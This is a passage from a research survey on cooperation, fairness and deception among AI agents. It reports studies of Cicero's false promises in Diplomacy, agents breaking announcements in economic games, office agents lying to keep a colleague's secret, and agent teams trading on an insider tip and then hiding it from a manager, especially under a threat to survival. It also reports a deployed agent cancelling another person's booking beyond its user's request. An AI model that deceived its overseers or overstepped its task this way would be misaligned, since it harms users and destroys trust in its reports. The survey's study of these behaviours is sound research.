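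Stastny and colleagues observe that adding a second rule to an agent's set can't leave either side worse off, which is true if the partner's behaviour stays the same. But a designer who knows that most agents on the market are flexible has a reason to build an inflexible one, much as a flexible human bargainer gains by seeming obstinate.

A cleverer learning method can't remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose agent 1 insists on Bach with a policy that gives agent 2 no reason to refuse. Then agent 2 can't get more than 1 by holding out for Stravinsky, because it gets 1 by going along. Similarly, if agent 2's policy gives agent 1 no reason to refuse Stravinsky, agent 1 can't get more than 2 by holding out for Bach. When both agents use such policies, they can get at most (2, 1), which is worse for both than the coin toss. If either agent did better than this in a dispute, it would have gained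 by insisting, so its partner would be exploitable. Stastny and colleagues prove the general version of this limit, which holds even if the agents can communicate.

### Known rewards and reasonable designers

Stastny and colleagues state two assumptions behind these results, one of which is that each agent knows the other's rewards. An amTFT agent needs this knowledge during play to work out what a partner following another rule would do.

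If rewards are private, an agent may gain by lying about them even when all the agents have agreed on one of the four rules. Private rewards also weaken the test for cheating, because a cheat with enough freedom to invent its rewards can make almost any behaviour look like the sincere application of some fairness rule. An agent that punishes only behaviour that no rule can explain would then punish very little.

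The other assumption is that the designers are reasonable, meaning that they accept the coin toss in symmetric games and don't insist on outcomes that no impartial rule would choose. Stastny and colleagues consider this a minimal requirement, because designers know that insisting on such outcomes risks failure.

A reasonable designer can still be opportunistic. Every rule in the concert game is impartial, so a company can look at the payoffs first and then sincerely defend whichever rule suits it. Assuming that designers are reasonable excludes the most extreme demands, which limits what a flexible agent can lose, but insisting is just as profitable within that limit.

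The remedy also covers only the rules that its designer listed, so a partner that follows a different rule seems to be cheating or behaving inexplicably. Agents may also disagree about facts rather than fairness. Two agents that both want the largest total can make different choices because they have learned different models of what each choice leads to.

### Proportionate punishment

If some disputes will remain, the severity of the punishment matters. Stastny and colleagues show that policies can be optimal under their own fairness rules and still end in permanent conflict. Each agent treats the other's first unexpected move as a breach, and from then on tries only to keep the other's payoff down. In the concert game, the second friend's harshest punishment is to choose Stravinsky every time. It would do the same if it were insisting on equality, so the first friend can't tell whether it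 is being punished.

Baumann argues that punishment should be proportionate and never permanent, especially between agents with different notions of fairness. Such agents may be unable to cooperate fully, but they can often preserve some cooperation. He compares this to criminal law, which forbids particularly harmful acts and doesn't require people to be as helpful as possible.

His proposal, Gradual Tit-for-Tat, replaces the choice between cooperating and punishing with a sliding scale. Agent 1 maximizes V1 + α·V2, where V1 and V2 are the two agents' expected rewards and α runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (equal concern for both). An agent with α = 0.5 will give up 1 unit of reward so that its partner gains 3, but an agent with α = 0.2 won't. The agent estimates its partner's α and adopts the same value.

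An agent can estimate how cooperative its partner is from the partner's actions or from its own rewards. For example, an agent might think its partner is equally likely to be cooperative or selfish, and that a cooperative partner would take a disputed coin 10% of the time and a selfish one 60%. If the partner takes the coin, the agent lowers its estimate of the chance that the partner is cooperative from 50% to 14%. It then becomes less generous, but doesn't go straight to full punishment.

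Baumann's set-up assumes that the agents already agree on which fairness rule is right. If they don't, each will underestimate the other's cooperation, even when it is sincere. Suppose each agent appears 20% less cooperative to the other than it is, and each copies what it sees. After ten exchanges, a weight of 1 will have fallen to about 0.11. Baumann suggests adding a small allowance to the estimate to correct for this. With an allowance of 0.1, the weights would settle at 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. With 0.2, the agents would remain fully cooperative. But a completely selfish partner would receive the same allowance indefinitely, so tolerating more sincere disagreement again lets exploiters take more. Baumann proposed the method without testing it.

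### Attempts to soften the trade-off

Some later learning methods resist exploitation better. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that makes mutually beneficial actions more likely when the interaction has gone well so far, and reports the best results yet for both cooperation and resistance to exploitation in a range of social dilemmas. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser, 2026) uses agents' exploitability to bring about cooperation. Training against many different partners taught the agents to adapt to whomever they met, which left them open to extortion. When two of these agents tried to shape each other's behaviour, the mutual pressure led them to cooperate.

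Pressure of this kind can move two agents away from mutual defection, but it gives them no reason to choose Bach over Stravinsky. To see how learning agents handle such choices, researchers need test games that include them, and *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy, is one candidate. On a small version of the board, two players border the same neutral province, and the game has two efficient equilibria that differ in who takes it.

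A different approach is to assume that the agents will disagree and to reduce what they lose by it. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the partner also does worse than under the deal one considers fair. In his example, an agent believes that (12, 12) is fair, and both sides get 8 if they fail to agree. The agent should refuse (9, 14), because accepting would teach others to demand the same. But if its partner believes that (11, 13) is fair, the two can settle on (10, 11). The partner then gets 11 instead of the 12 it would have got under (12, 12), so it gains nothing by claiming more.

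In the concert game, this principle leads to (2, 1), the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. Each friend gets exactly the payoff that the other considers fair for them. They can reach this outcome by spending a third of their evenings at Bach, a third at Stravinsky and a third apart.

One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed this kind of outcome as a general solution. Others objected that a partner would then lose nothing by exaggerating its claim, so even a slight error or a little spite could lead it to do so. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) works out a version with a penalty. Two agents could get 1 each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each therefore caps the other's payoff at 0.8, and lowers that cap by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1. They end up with about 0.77 each, slightly less than the 0.8 each was willing to grant.

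*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows when self-interested agents would choose such a fallback. The agents are programs that can read each other's code, and each has a default demand. If the demands are incompatible, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, which can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, the programs take an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they get the outcome of their incompatible demands.

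An agent might fear that announcing a fallback weakens its position. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and colleagues have the agent add only outcomes that give the partner no more than it would get from its worst efficient agreement or was already getting, whichever is higher. The partner therefore has no reason to hold out for these outcomes. If both agents follow this rule, each is sure of at least its own worst efficient payoff, which in the concert game again means (2, 1).

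The proof requires that the programs read each other perfectly and that each agent be certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that no higher payoff can be guaranteed in this way. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) found methods that, in some settings, efficiently decide whether such an improvement exists, and proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

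Making a clash less harmful also changes what agents demand. If a clash in the concert game gives (2, 1) instead of nothing, agent 1 gets 2 against an insistent partner whether or not it insists. Against a flexible partner, it gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. Agent 2 has the same incentives. Insisting is therefore never worse for either agent and sometimes better, so both insist and get (2, 1), when two flexible agents would have averaged (3, 1.5).

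A small penalty for clashing wastes little when agents sincerely disagree, but it hardly discourages them from insisting. If a clash leaves agent 1 with x less than its fallback of 2, agent 1 does better by insisting whenever the chance that agent 2 insists is below 1/(1 + x). This threshold is 33% in the original game, where x = 2, and 83% when x = 0.2.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026*, the research group held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make their systems more likely to use these fallbacks, and published a research agenda in April.

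## When language-model agents lie to one another, 2022–2026

The learning agents in the last section could communicate only through their moves. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can also make promises, give reasons and deny accusations in plain English. Its partners have to decide which messages to believe.

### Cicero's promises

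Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. Players rarely get far without allies, but no rule requires them to keep promises. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 games of an online league, without telling its 82 opponents during play that it was a program. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report an average score of 25.8% for Cicero and 12.4% for the people it played. They also describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

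Cicero's designers tried to make it honest by having it plan first and write afterwards:

1. A planning program predicts what the other players will do and picks Cicero's moves for the turn.
2. A language model writes a message to fit those moves and the moves that Cicero would like the recipient to make.
3. Filters discard many of the messages that contradict the plan, and those that would give away enough to make the plan less valuable.
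4. Cicero plans again after every message it sends or receives, and plays its latest plan at the end of the turn.

The designers trained the language model on human games, in which players often lie. They therefore used a second model, trained only on conversations that a lie detector classified as truthful, to label each message with the moves it seemed to promise.

A promise could match Cicero's plan when Cicero wrote it and contradict a new plan a few minutes later. Promises about later turns had little to do with Cicero's own planning, because the moves behind them came from a model that imitated human players. Even within a turn, messages did not always match the plan. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of unfiltered messages to be consistent with it, and in another test the filter caught about two thirds of the contradictions.

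Early reports mostly accepted that Cicero was honest. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* described it as "almost entirely honest". Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* quotes Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the project, who found that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, even if it told players it was about to attack them. Cicero held back some information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Mike Lewis of Meta was more careful. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes him saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" but that "sometimes it changes its mind".

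Peter Park and colleagues, who had read transcripts of Cicero's games, disputed this in 2023 in another survey titled *AI Deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it made the promise after agreeing on the attack. In another game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked about its absence, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

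The North Sea transcript is good evidence that Cicero made a false promise, but weaker evidence that it planned one. The promise was about what Cicero would do if someone attacked, while its planning covered only its moves for the current turn. The language model may simply have written what a human negotiator would write at that point. This explanation fits Cicero's claim about a girlfriend even better, since its planning didn't cover server failures at all. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require a plan, only a regular pattern of causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. But a few striking examples can't show how regular the pattern was.

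In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured deception in 24 games of Diplomacy, each played by two to four people against copies of Cicero. The people knew that a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. The human players marked each message they thought was a lie, and the researchers used software to compare promised moves with actual moves.

| Sender and recipient | Recipient suspected a lie | Program found a broken promise |
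|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 14.4% | 0.76% |
| People to people | 7.1% | 1.5% |
| People to Cicero | not applicable | 1.2% |

People suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, although it seems to have broken fewer promises. Their suspicions were unreliable, because they spotted only five of the 45 lies they admitted telling each other. They also admitted telling Cicero 273 lies, about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to people.

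The figures for broken promises are rough. Only about half of the messages the program flagged were actually broken promises, and it couldn't detect the kind of betrayal that most concerned Park and colleagues, in which a player turns on an ally without having promised a particular move. Cicero therefore probably broke promises about specific moves no more often than people did, but its record as an ally remains unclear.

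Deception seems to explain little of Cicero's success at Diplomacy. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that the best form of communication gained players about 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that count toward winning) than random messages did, while playing as France instead of Russia gained them 2.8 more.

### A role that calls for lies

In the party game Among Us, impostors can hardly win by telling the truth. Crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while one or more impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

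In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors. Meta's Llama 3.2, an older model, played every part. Another language model, Gemini, then sorted the deceptive statements by type. It classed 91.2% as vague or evasive, 2.2% as false and 0.7% as omitting something important, and could not classify the rest. The number of deceptive statements of each type did not predict who won.

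Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies but not vague ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test a model without it. Gemini also applied the labels to crewmates' statements, and an innocent crewmate who says "I didn't really see what happened" may be telling the truth. Vague statements were more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But each ejection requires a meeting, and more meetings lead to more statements of every kind.

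### Broken announcements in repeated games

Economic games let researchers measure deception more precisely, because a program can compare what an agent announces with what it does. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 play six such games for ten rounds each. They ran each of the 126 combinations of game and group 20 times, for about 126,000 decisions.

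In each round, an agent writes a private plan, makes a non-binding announcement to the others, hears theirs, and then acts. The prompt instructs the agent to maximize its own outcome and does not mention lying. However, it includes separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two can differ. An agent breaks its announcement if it acts differently, and Shi and colleagues count the break as planned if the private plan already described it.

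How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any agent makes, so the agents have much to gain from coordinating. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but each gets a payoff of only 2 if they all do, compared with 3 if they all order cheap ones.

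In settings where agents broke nearly all their announcements, they had planned more than 90% of the breaks. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, in which one agent has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It had planned only 4.5% of its breaks there, so it seems mostly to have changed its choice after hearing the others.

Even planned breaks of an announcement can be harmless. In the Diner's Dilemma, the GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals, ordered expensive ones and got 2 each. The Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, 98.4% of the time, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which gave them 2.99 each. The rate of broken announcements therefore doesn't distinguish a group that cooperates almost perfectly from one that never cooperates.

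A broken announcement may not deceive anyone either. After each round, the agents rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5, and trust among the GPT-5.2 diners never rose much above 1. They kept breaking at least 90% of their announcements for all ten rounds, but they had apparently stopped believing each other, so in Sobel's terms these were lies without deception.

Other agents became more honest with experience in some games. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2's rate of dishonesty fell from almost 100% to 1% by the ninth round of a game about contributing to a shared fund, but rose from 10% to more than 30% in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

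The most harmful lies occurred when Shi and colleagues mixed models. In the dining game, a single Llama agent playing with four Claude agents got 0.02 per round while they got 2.62 each. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it got 0.82 and they got 2.37. When the others announced cheap meals, Llama ordered a cheap meal too, but they then ordered expensive ones. Letting Llama announce last, after hearing everyone else, lowered its payoff further, to −0.10 with Claude and 0.23 with GPT-5.2. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. They were much smaller in the other games, where following an announcement doesn't directly raise the announcer's payoff.

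GPT-5.2 and Claude agents could not exploit each other this way. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, both models falsely announced cheap meals about 90% of the time in the first round. By the fourth round they all truthfully announced expensive ones, and their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4. But they did not become more cooperative. They ordered expensive meals throughout and never got more than 2 each.

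### A secret to keep at work

The agents in these games lied for points, but *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) gave agents an office task with no score. In a simulated company, personal agents negotiate over chat to assign the employees they represent to two projects. Alice and Carol are data scientists, and one of them must work with Bob, an engineer. Their private messages show that both refuse because he has harassed them, and that they want this kept secret.

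Each agent is told only to handle the assignment and not to reveal what its employee has said in private. The agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for reasons. An agent trying to avoid Bob can mislead the others, reveal the secret, decline to give a reason, or give in. It can avoid lying by declining or giving in, but declining can block the assignment and giving in lets its employee down.

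Taraz and colleagues ran the task ten times with each of seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which gave 140 agents for Alice and Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

- 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was especially well prepared for the other project.
- 66 misled without saying anything false, by presenting a true but minor consideration as their real reason.
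- 28 did neither.

A language model checked the messages for deception, and people reviewed every one it flagged. The deception achieved little. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both projects staffed, and in most of the others neither agent gave in.

Taraz and colleagues then varied the instruction about confidentiality:

| Instruction | Revealed the secret | Made false claims | Misled without false claims | Did not deceive |
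|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Do not reveal or hint at private matters | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Stronger and more specific | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

Asking for confidentiality made agents more deceptive, although nobody instructed them to deceive. A stronger request protected the secret almost completely without increasing deception. Explicitly telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf had little effect. False claims came from 30 of 100 agents with that instruction and 28 of 100 without it.

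The clearest evidence about motive comes from a variation in which Alice wishes to avoid Bob and a colleague asks her for a meeting at 4 p.m., the only time Bob is free. Her agent can accept the meeting and then present it as a fixed commitment. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in eight of ten runs. In a control version where Alice had no such wish, her agent usually offered to move the meeting. The calendar was the same in both versions, so her wish to avoid Bob must have made the difference.

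### Do groups lie more?

In another experiment, a simulated investment firm has a public recommendation to hold a stock and a secret tip that the company is about to merge. Trading on the tip would be insider trading. An agent decides whether to trade and explains its decision to a manager, who then asks directly whether it knew about the merger. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three, in which one gathers information, one recommends a strategy, and one decides and writes the report.

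The experiments used seven open-weight models, all older than those in the office study. The instructions were ethical, neutral, profit-maximizing or ruthless, and none told the agents to use the tip or hide it. Each run also applied one of five kinds of pressure: a threat to survival, a high or low risk of getting caught, or an earlier strong or weak refusal to trade. With 100 runs per combination, there were 14,000 runs for single agents and 14,000 for teams. An automated judge classified the results.

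| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, among those that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Persistent deception was twice as common in teams as in single agents, but nearly all of the increase came from teams trading more often. Agents that had traded almost always lied about it, whether they worked alone or in a team. If teams had traded as rarely as single agents but still lied at the teams' actual rates, the rate of persistent deception would have been 0.354 × 0.914 × 0.998, or 32.3%, barely more than the single agents' 31%.

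The reason teams traded more is less clear. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant private signals as well as public ones, so the tip may have looked like ordinary input to the agent that had to decide. The comparison changes both the roles and the number of agents, so it can't show which mattered.

The threat to survival had the strongest effect, raising persistent deception to 87% in teams, compared with 36% for single agents. The gap was largest under ethical instructions, which mostly restrained single agents (about 9%) but did little to restrain teams (80%). Under ruthless instructions, the gap was only 19 percentage points because single agents often deceived too.

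Onyame and colleagues then tried to train the models out of this, in two stages. Each model first learned from general examples of honesty, such as admitting an earlier lie, with no examples of insider trading. In the second stage, which gives the method its name, PACT, the model writes its own answers to new prompts. At each word, a smaller model with honesty training gives its own probabilities for the next word, and training reduces the difference

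D = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the probability that the model in training gives to word v, and q(v) is the smaller model's probability. Suppose the only possible next words are "yes" and "no", and the smaller model gives "no" a probability of 10%. If the larger model gives it 50%, D is 0.51. If it gives it 20%, D is only 0.04. Training therefore pushes hardest against words that the larger model favours and the honest one would seldom use.

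| Persistent deception, among all runs | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After the honesty examples | 16% | 30% |
| After both stages | 6% | 15% |

Persistent deception fell most sharply, from 80% to 3%, in teams facing a threat to survival under ethical instructions. Averaged over all four instructions, it fell from 87% to 28% in teams facing the same threat. But the second stage slightly raised persistent deception, from 12% to 14%, in teams that used the smallest Llama model and faced a high risk of getting caught. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about three percentage points.

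The honesty examples seem to have worked mostly by discouraging the trade. After that stage, 37% of teams still traded on the tip, and 32% of all teams both traded and hid it. So about 86% of the teams that traded still lied in their report, down from 91%. This is an improvement, but a firm couldn't rely on these agents to admit a bad trade.

### Failure without a liar

Broken promises can also occur in a group where no agent chose to deceive. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents play a version of Stag Hunt. An agent that hunts stag gets 4 if at least three agents do so and 0 otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 2. The agents choose in turn and see the earlier choices. But the simulator secretly reverses some agents' choices, both in the public record and in the game itself, and adds a plausible reason for each reversed choice.

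The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when one of the five agents was affected, but only 12% of the time when four were. With four affected, the five agents' original choices would have succeeded 78% of the time, so most of the drop came directly from the simulator reversing choices. For example, if all five agents choose stag and the simulator reverses three of them, only two hunters remain.

The agents chose stag more often when the record showed others doing so. Simple rules that estimate from the record whether enough others will hunt stag correctly predicted 83–85% of 2,852 decisions by unaffected agents. But the simulator changed the moves along with the messages, so the experiment can't show how much damage false messages would do by themselves. The five-agent games also had no version without reversals for comparison.

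An observer who saw only the public record would think that many of these agents had refused to cooperate. Similar mistakes are possible in the other studies, since a false statement can come from confusion or bad information. How well the experiments separate the possible causes of deception varies a good deal:

| Possible cause | Most relevant evidence | How well the evidence isolates it |
|---|---|---|
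| An instruction to deceive | Agents deceived in the office and at the investment firm without one | It shows that no instruction is needed, but not how much one would add |
| A role that requires deception | Impostors in Among Us | Poorly, because crewmates' vague statements also counted |
| A conflict between goals | The 4 p.m. meeting, with and without the wish to avoid Bob | Well, but in a single scenario |
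| Competitive pressure | The same model in six different games | Partly, because the games also differ in complexity |
| Plain error | The reversed choices in Stag Hunt | Well for the effects, because the simulator caused the errors |

The threat to survival at the investment firm falls somewhere between a conflict of goals and competition. The threat changed while the scenario stayed the same, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that pressure matters, at least for these older models.

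### What a deception rate predicts

How often a deployed agent deceives depends on how often it meets situations that reward deception and how often it deceives in them. Experiments usually create such a situation in every trial. If one office task in 200 involved a conflict like the one over Bob, and agents deceived in 80% of those cases, they would deceive in 0.4% of all tasks. None of these studies estimates how common such conflicts are.

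The second figure doesn't carry over well between situations either. In the original office task, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, while every Kimi K3 agent deceived. In the second test, which involved the 4 p.m. meeting, GPT-5.6 Sol usually used the misleading excuse and Kimi K3 rarely did. A stricter confidentiality instruction in the second test may explain part of the change. Still, a company that chose the more honest model from the first test would have had the less honest one in the second, even though both tests used the same simulated office. Shi and colleagues and Taraz and colleagues both warn against using their rates as estimates for other settings.

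Experiments do show what agents can do without being asked, which helps in deciding what to test. Deployed agents already make similar decisions on their users' behalf. Taraz and colleagues cite a case from August 2026 in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's booking to do so. No deception was reported, but like the office agents, this agent went beyond what the user asked for to get what he wanted.

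A company that wants to know how its agents will behave therefore has to test them on the task and with the partners they will have. A test that used only Llama agents would not have revealed Llama's losses at dinner.

### Did the agents intend to deceive?

Taraz and colleagues follow Park and colleagues in defining deception by behaviour alone. This is sensible because the reasoning a model writes down may not reflect the process that produced its answer. Shi and colleagues make the same point about their agents' private plans, which they treat as self-reports of intent. A false claim also does the same harm to whoever acts on it, regardless of why it was made.

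But counting only mismatches between words and deeds puts Llama's harmless dinner announcements in the same category as GPT-5.2's. Telling them apart requires asking what purpose the false statement served. The control version of the 4 p.m. meeting comes close to a test for intention in Ward and colleagues' sense, because the excuse mostly disappeared when there was no reason to avoid Bob. This is better evidence of purpose than anything an agent wrote in its private reasoning, and using it doesn't require deciding whether a language model has a mind.

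But it is evidence about only one kind of act in one situation. A model that breaks 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another doesn't have a general intention to deceive or a general commitment to honesty.

An agent's beliefs are harder to establish than its purposes. Of the 41 agents in the office study that made false claims, 20 first wrote in their reasoning that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Carol's agent, for example, noted that calling her strong for the project would contradict the evidence, but later concluded that doing so was "not a lie". These agents resemble Snooper Cooper, who took a pill so that he could sincerely say the earth was flat, but there is no evidence that they set out to change their own minds. A rule against saying what one believes to be false might excuse them, and would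 give an agent a reason to convince itself of whatever it needed to say.

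## Fair dealing and exploitation when AI agents negotiate

Companies and shoppers have begun to let language-model agents negotiate for them. An agent that never lies can still make a terrible deal for its user, or an excellent one at someone else's expense. Prices now depend partly on what these agents treat as a fair deal and whether the other side can exploit that.

### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982, is the standard laboratory test of fairness in bargaining. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way; if not, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing. In experiments, proposers usually offer 40–50% of the sum, and responders reject offers below 20% about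 half the time.

The game separates making fair offers from refusing unfair ones, though both are seen as fairness. Suppose a hard bargainer offers 10%, accepts nothing below 50%, and takes turns as proposer with a partner. An agreeable partner who offers half and accepts anything averages 30% of the money, and the hard bargainer averages 70%. If the partner offers half but refuses anything below 40%, both average 25%. Refusing low offers costs the partner 5 points and the hard bargainer 45, which gives the hard bargainer a strong reason to offer more next time.

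### Machines that reward higher demands

Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, used the ultimatum game to ask whether a few fair machines could make a whole population fairer. The people in their model are simulated. Each has a strategy with two numbers, the share p that the person offers and the smallest share q that the person accepts. People learn by imitation. Person i copies person j's strategy with probability

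1 / (1 + e^(σ(W_i − W_j))),

where W_i and W_j are their average payoffs and σ measures how closely copying follows payoffs. At σ = 2000, the value in the main simulations, a person copies someone who earns only 0.001 more 88% of the time. Occasionally a person tries an entirely new strategy.

Without machines, people in this population end up offering nothing and accepting offers of nothing. People who accept small offers earn more than people who refuse them, so acceptance spreads and small offers become safe to make.

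The machines lead people to offer more and demand more. As responders, they accept an offer p with probability 1/(1 + e^(θ(p_c − p))), where p_c is the offer they accept half the time and θ sets how sharply acceptance rises around p_c. Larger offers therefore succeed more often. As proposers, they estimate the smallest share the person would accept and offer exactly that, so a person who demands more gets more.

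In the main simulations there are 100 people, one game in ten is with a machine, p_c is 25%, and nobody can tell machines from people. The population can settle in three ways:

- **General fairness.** Everyone offers and accepts the same share, close to the level that the machines set. With these settings, that is only about a quarter of the money.
- **General selfishness.** Everyone offers and accepts nothing, as if the machines were not there.
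- **Fairness towards machines only.** People demand half, the most the model allows, but offer less than half. They therefore reject all of each other's offers and make deals only with machines.

The last outcome is closer to a universal stalemate than to selfishness towards other people, which is what Cimpeanu and Stewart call it, and it wastes far more money than ordinary selfishness. When everyone offers nothing and accepts offers of nothing, every deal still goes through, and people average half the money because they take both roles equally often. In the stalemate, nobody gets anything in nine games out of ten. The machines cause this by giving people whatever they demand, which teaches people to demand more from everyone.

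General fairness also requires the machines to be strict. A person who offers one point more loses that point in every game with another person, and gains only because machines accept the higher offer more often. If one game in ten is against a machine, Cimpeanu and Stewart's equations imply that the machines' strictness, θ, must be at least about 50. At θ = 50, machines accept an offer of 20% only 8% of the time and an offer of 30% about 92% of the time.

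But such strict machines can't make a population that already offers nothing fairer, because a slightly larger offer is still almost certain to fail. At θ = 10, machines would reliably disrupt general selfishness if they took part in more than 62% of games, but at θ = 50 they would have to take part in nearly all of them. Raising p_c to 50% removes the stalemate, and the population becomes either completely fair or completely selfish, depending on where it starts.

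### When it pays to disclose being a machine

People may behave differently if they know they are dealing with a machine. The model allows both their offers and their demands to change, and assumes that a machine learns more about what people will accept if it discloses that it is a machine. Whether disclosure benefits the machine depends partly on how well it could already judge what people would accept.

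Suppose a person rejects any offer below 40% of a sum. A machine that guesses this minimum correctly half the time keeps 60% in those cases and nothing otherwise, so it earns an average of 0.30 of the sum. If it discloses that it is a machine, the person demands 44%, but the machine makes a tenth fewer mistakes. It is then right 55% of the time and earns 0.55 × 0.56 = 0.308, slightly more than before. With the same changes, a machine that was already right 90% of the time would drop from 0.54 to 0.51. In this example, the incentive to disclose disappears as the machine becomes more accurate.

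In the model, disclosure is always advantageous if people respond by offering the machine no less, or only slightly less, demand about as much as before, and become easier to read. If they do not become easier to read, disclosure is advantageous only if they treat the machine more generously. Cimpeanu and Stewart also studied a game of repeated favours, in which each player can give up some of their own payoff to give the other a larger benefit. When the benefit was 1.5 times the amount given up and the person insisted on 40% of the joint gains, only about one machine strategy in 10,000 satisfied the person. Disclosure usually made such strategies even rarer.

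### What language models call a fair price

In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei, Matthew Jackson and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT play the ultimatum game and several other classic games. The models tended to be more generous than the average person. Real language models don't follow a formula for accepting offers, but these acted as if they were maximizing the average of their own and their partner's payoffs. An agent that strictly followed this utilitarian rule would accept any offer in the ultimatum game, because refusing leaves both players with nothing.

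Agents haggling over a price often use a cruder standard, the midpoint between two offers. In a conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), both agents run on Claude Sonnet 5. The item costs the seller 35 dollars and is worth 41.40 to the buyer, and each agent knows only its own figure. The seller asks for 70. The buyer offers 32 and suggests "a fair middle ground". The seller comes down to 55, "to meet you partway", and the buyer accepts, although it would lose 13.60 dollars. A safeguard in the experiment blocks the trade, so both get nothing.

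A price of 38.20 would have given the buyer and seller equal gains. The midpoint of their opening offers was 51, far above what the item was worth to the buyer. Splitting the difference rewards whoever opens with the more extreme number, even though it looks impartial. Agents that know only their own valuation can't easily tell whose opening offer was more extreme.

Calling a price fair is also a sales technique. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could accept as little as 1.29 dollars, but offered the item at 1.95 and called this a fair price. If fairness means equal gains, the price was fair only if the item was worth 2.61 dollars to the buyer. The buyer could not check this because it did not know the seller's limit.

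These conversations are illustrations and don't show how often agents split the difference. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that opening offers matter. In that study, agents bargained over several issues at once, and some received information about what the other side wanted. They described the other side's preferences accurately, but often made concessions without getting anything they valued in return. The opening offers largely determined the final deal. When agents had to name what they wanted in exchange for each concession, their individual messages looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient.

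*Used Car Salesbots?* found that agents did not exploit an information advantage as a game-theoretic bargainer would. An agent with better information is therefore less dangerous than bargaining theory suggests, at least for now.

### Stronger models and weaker ones

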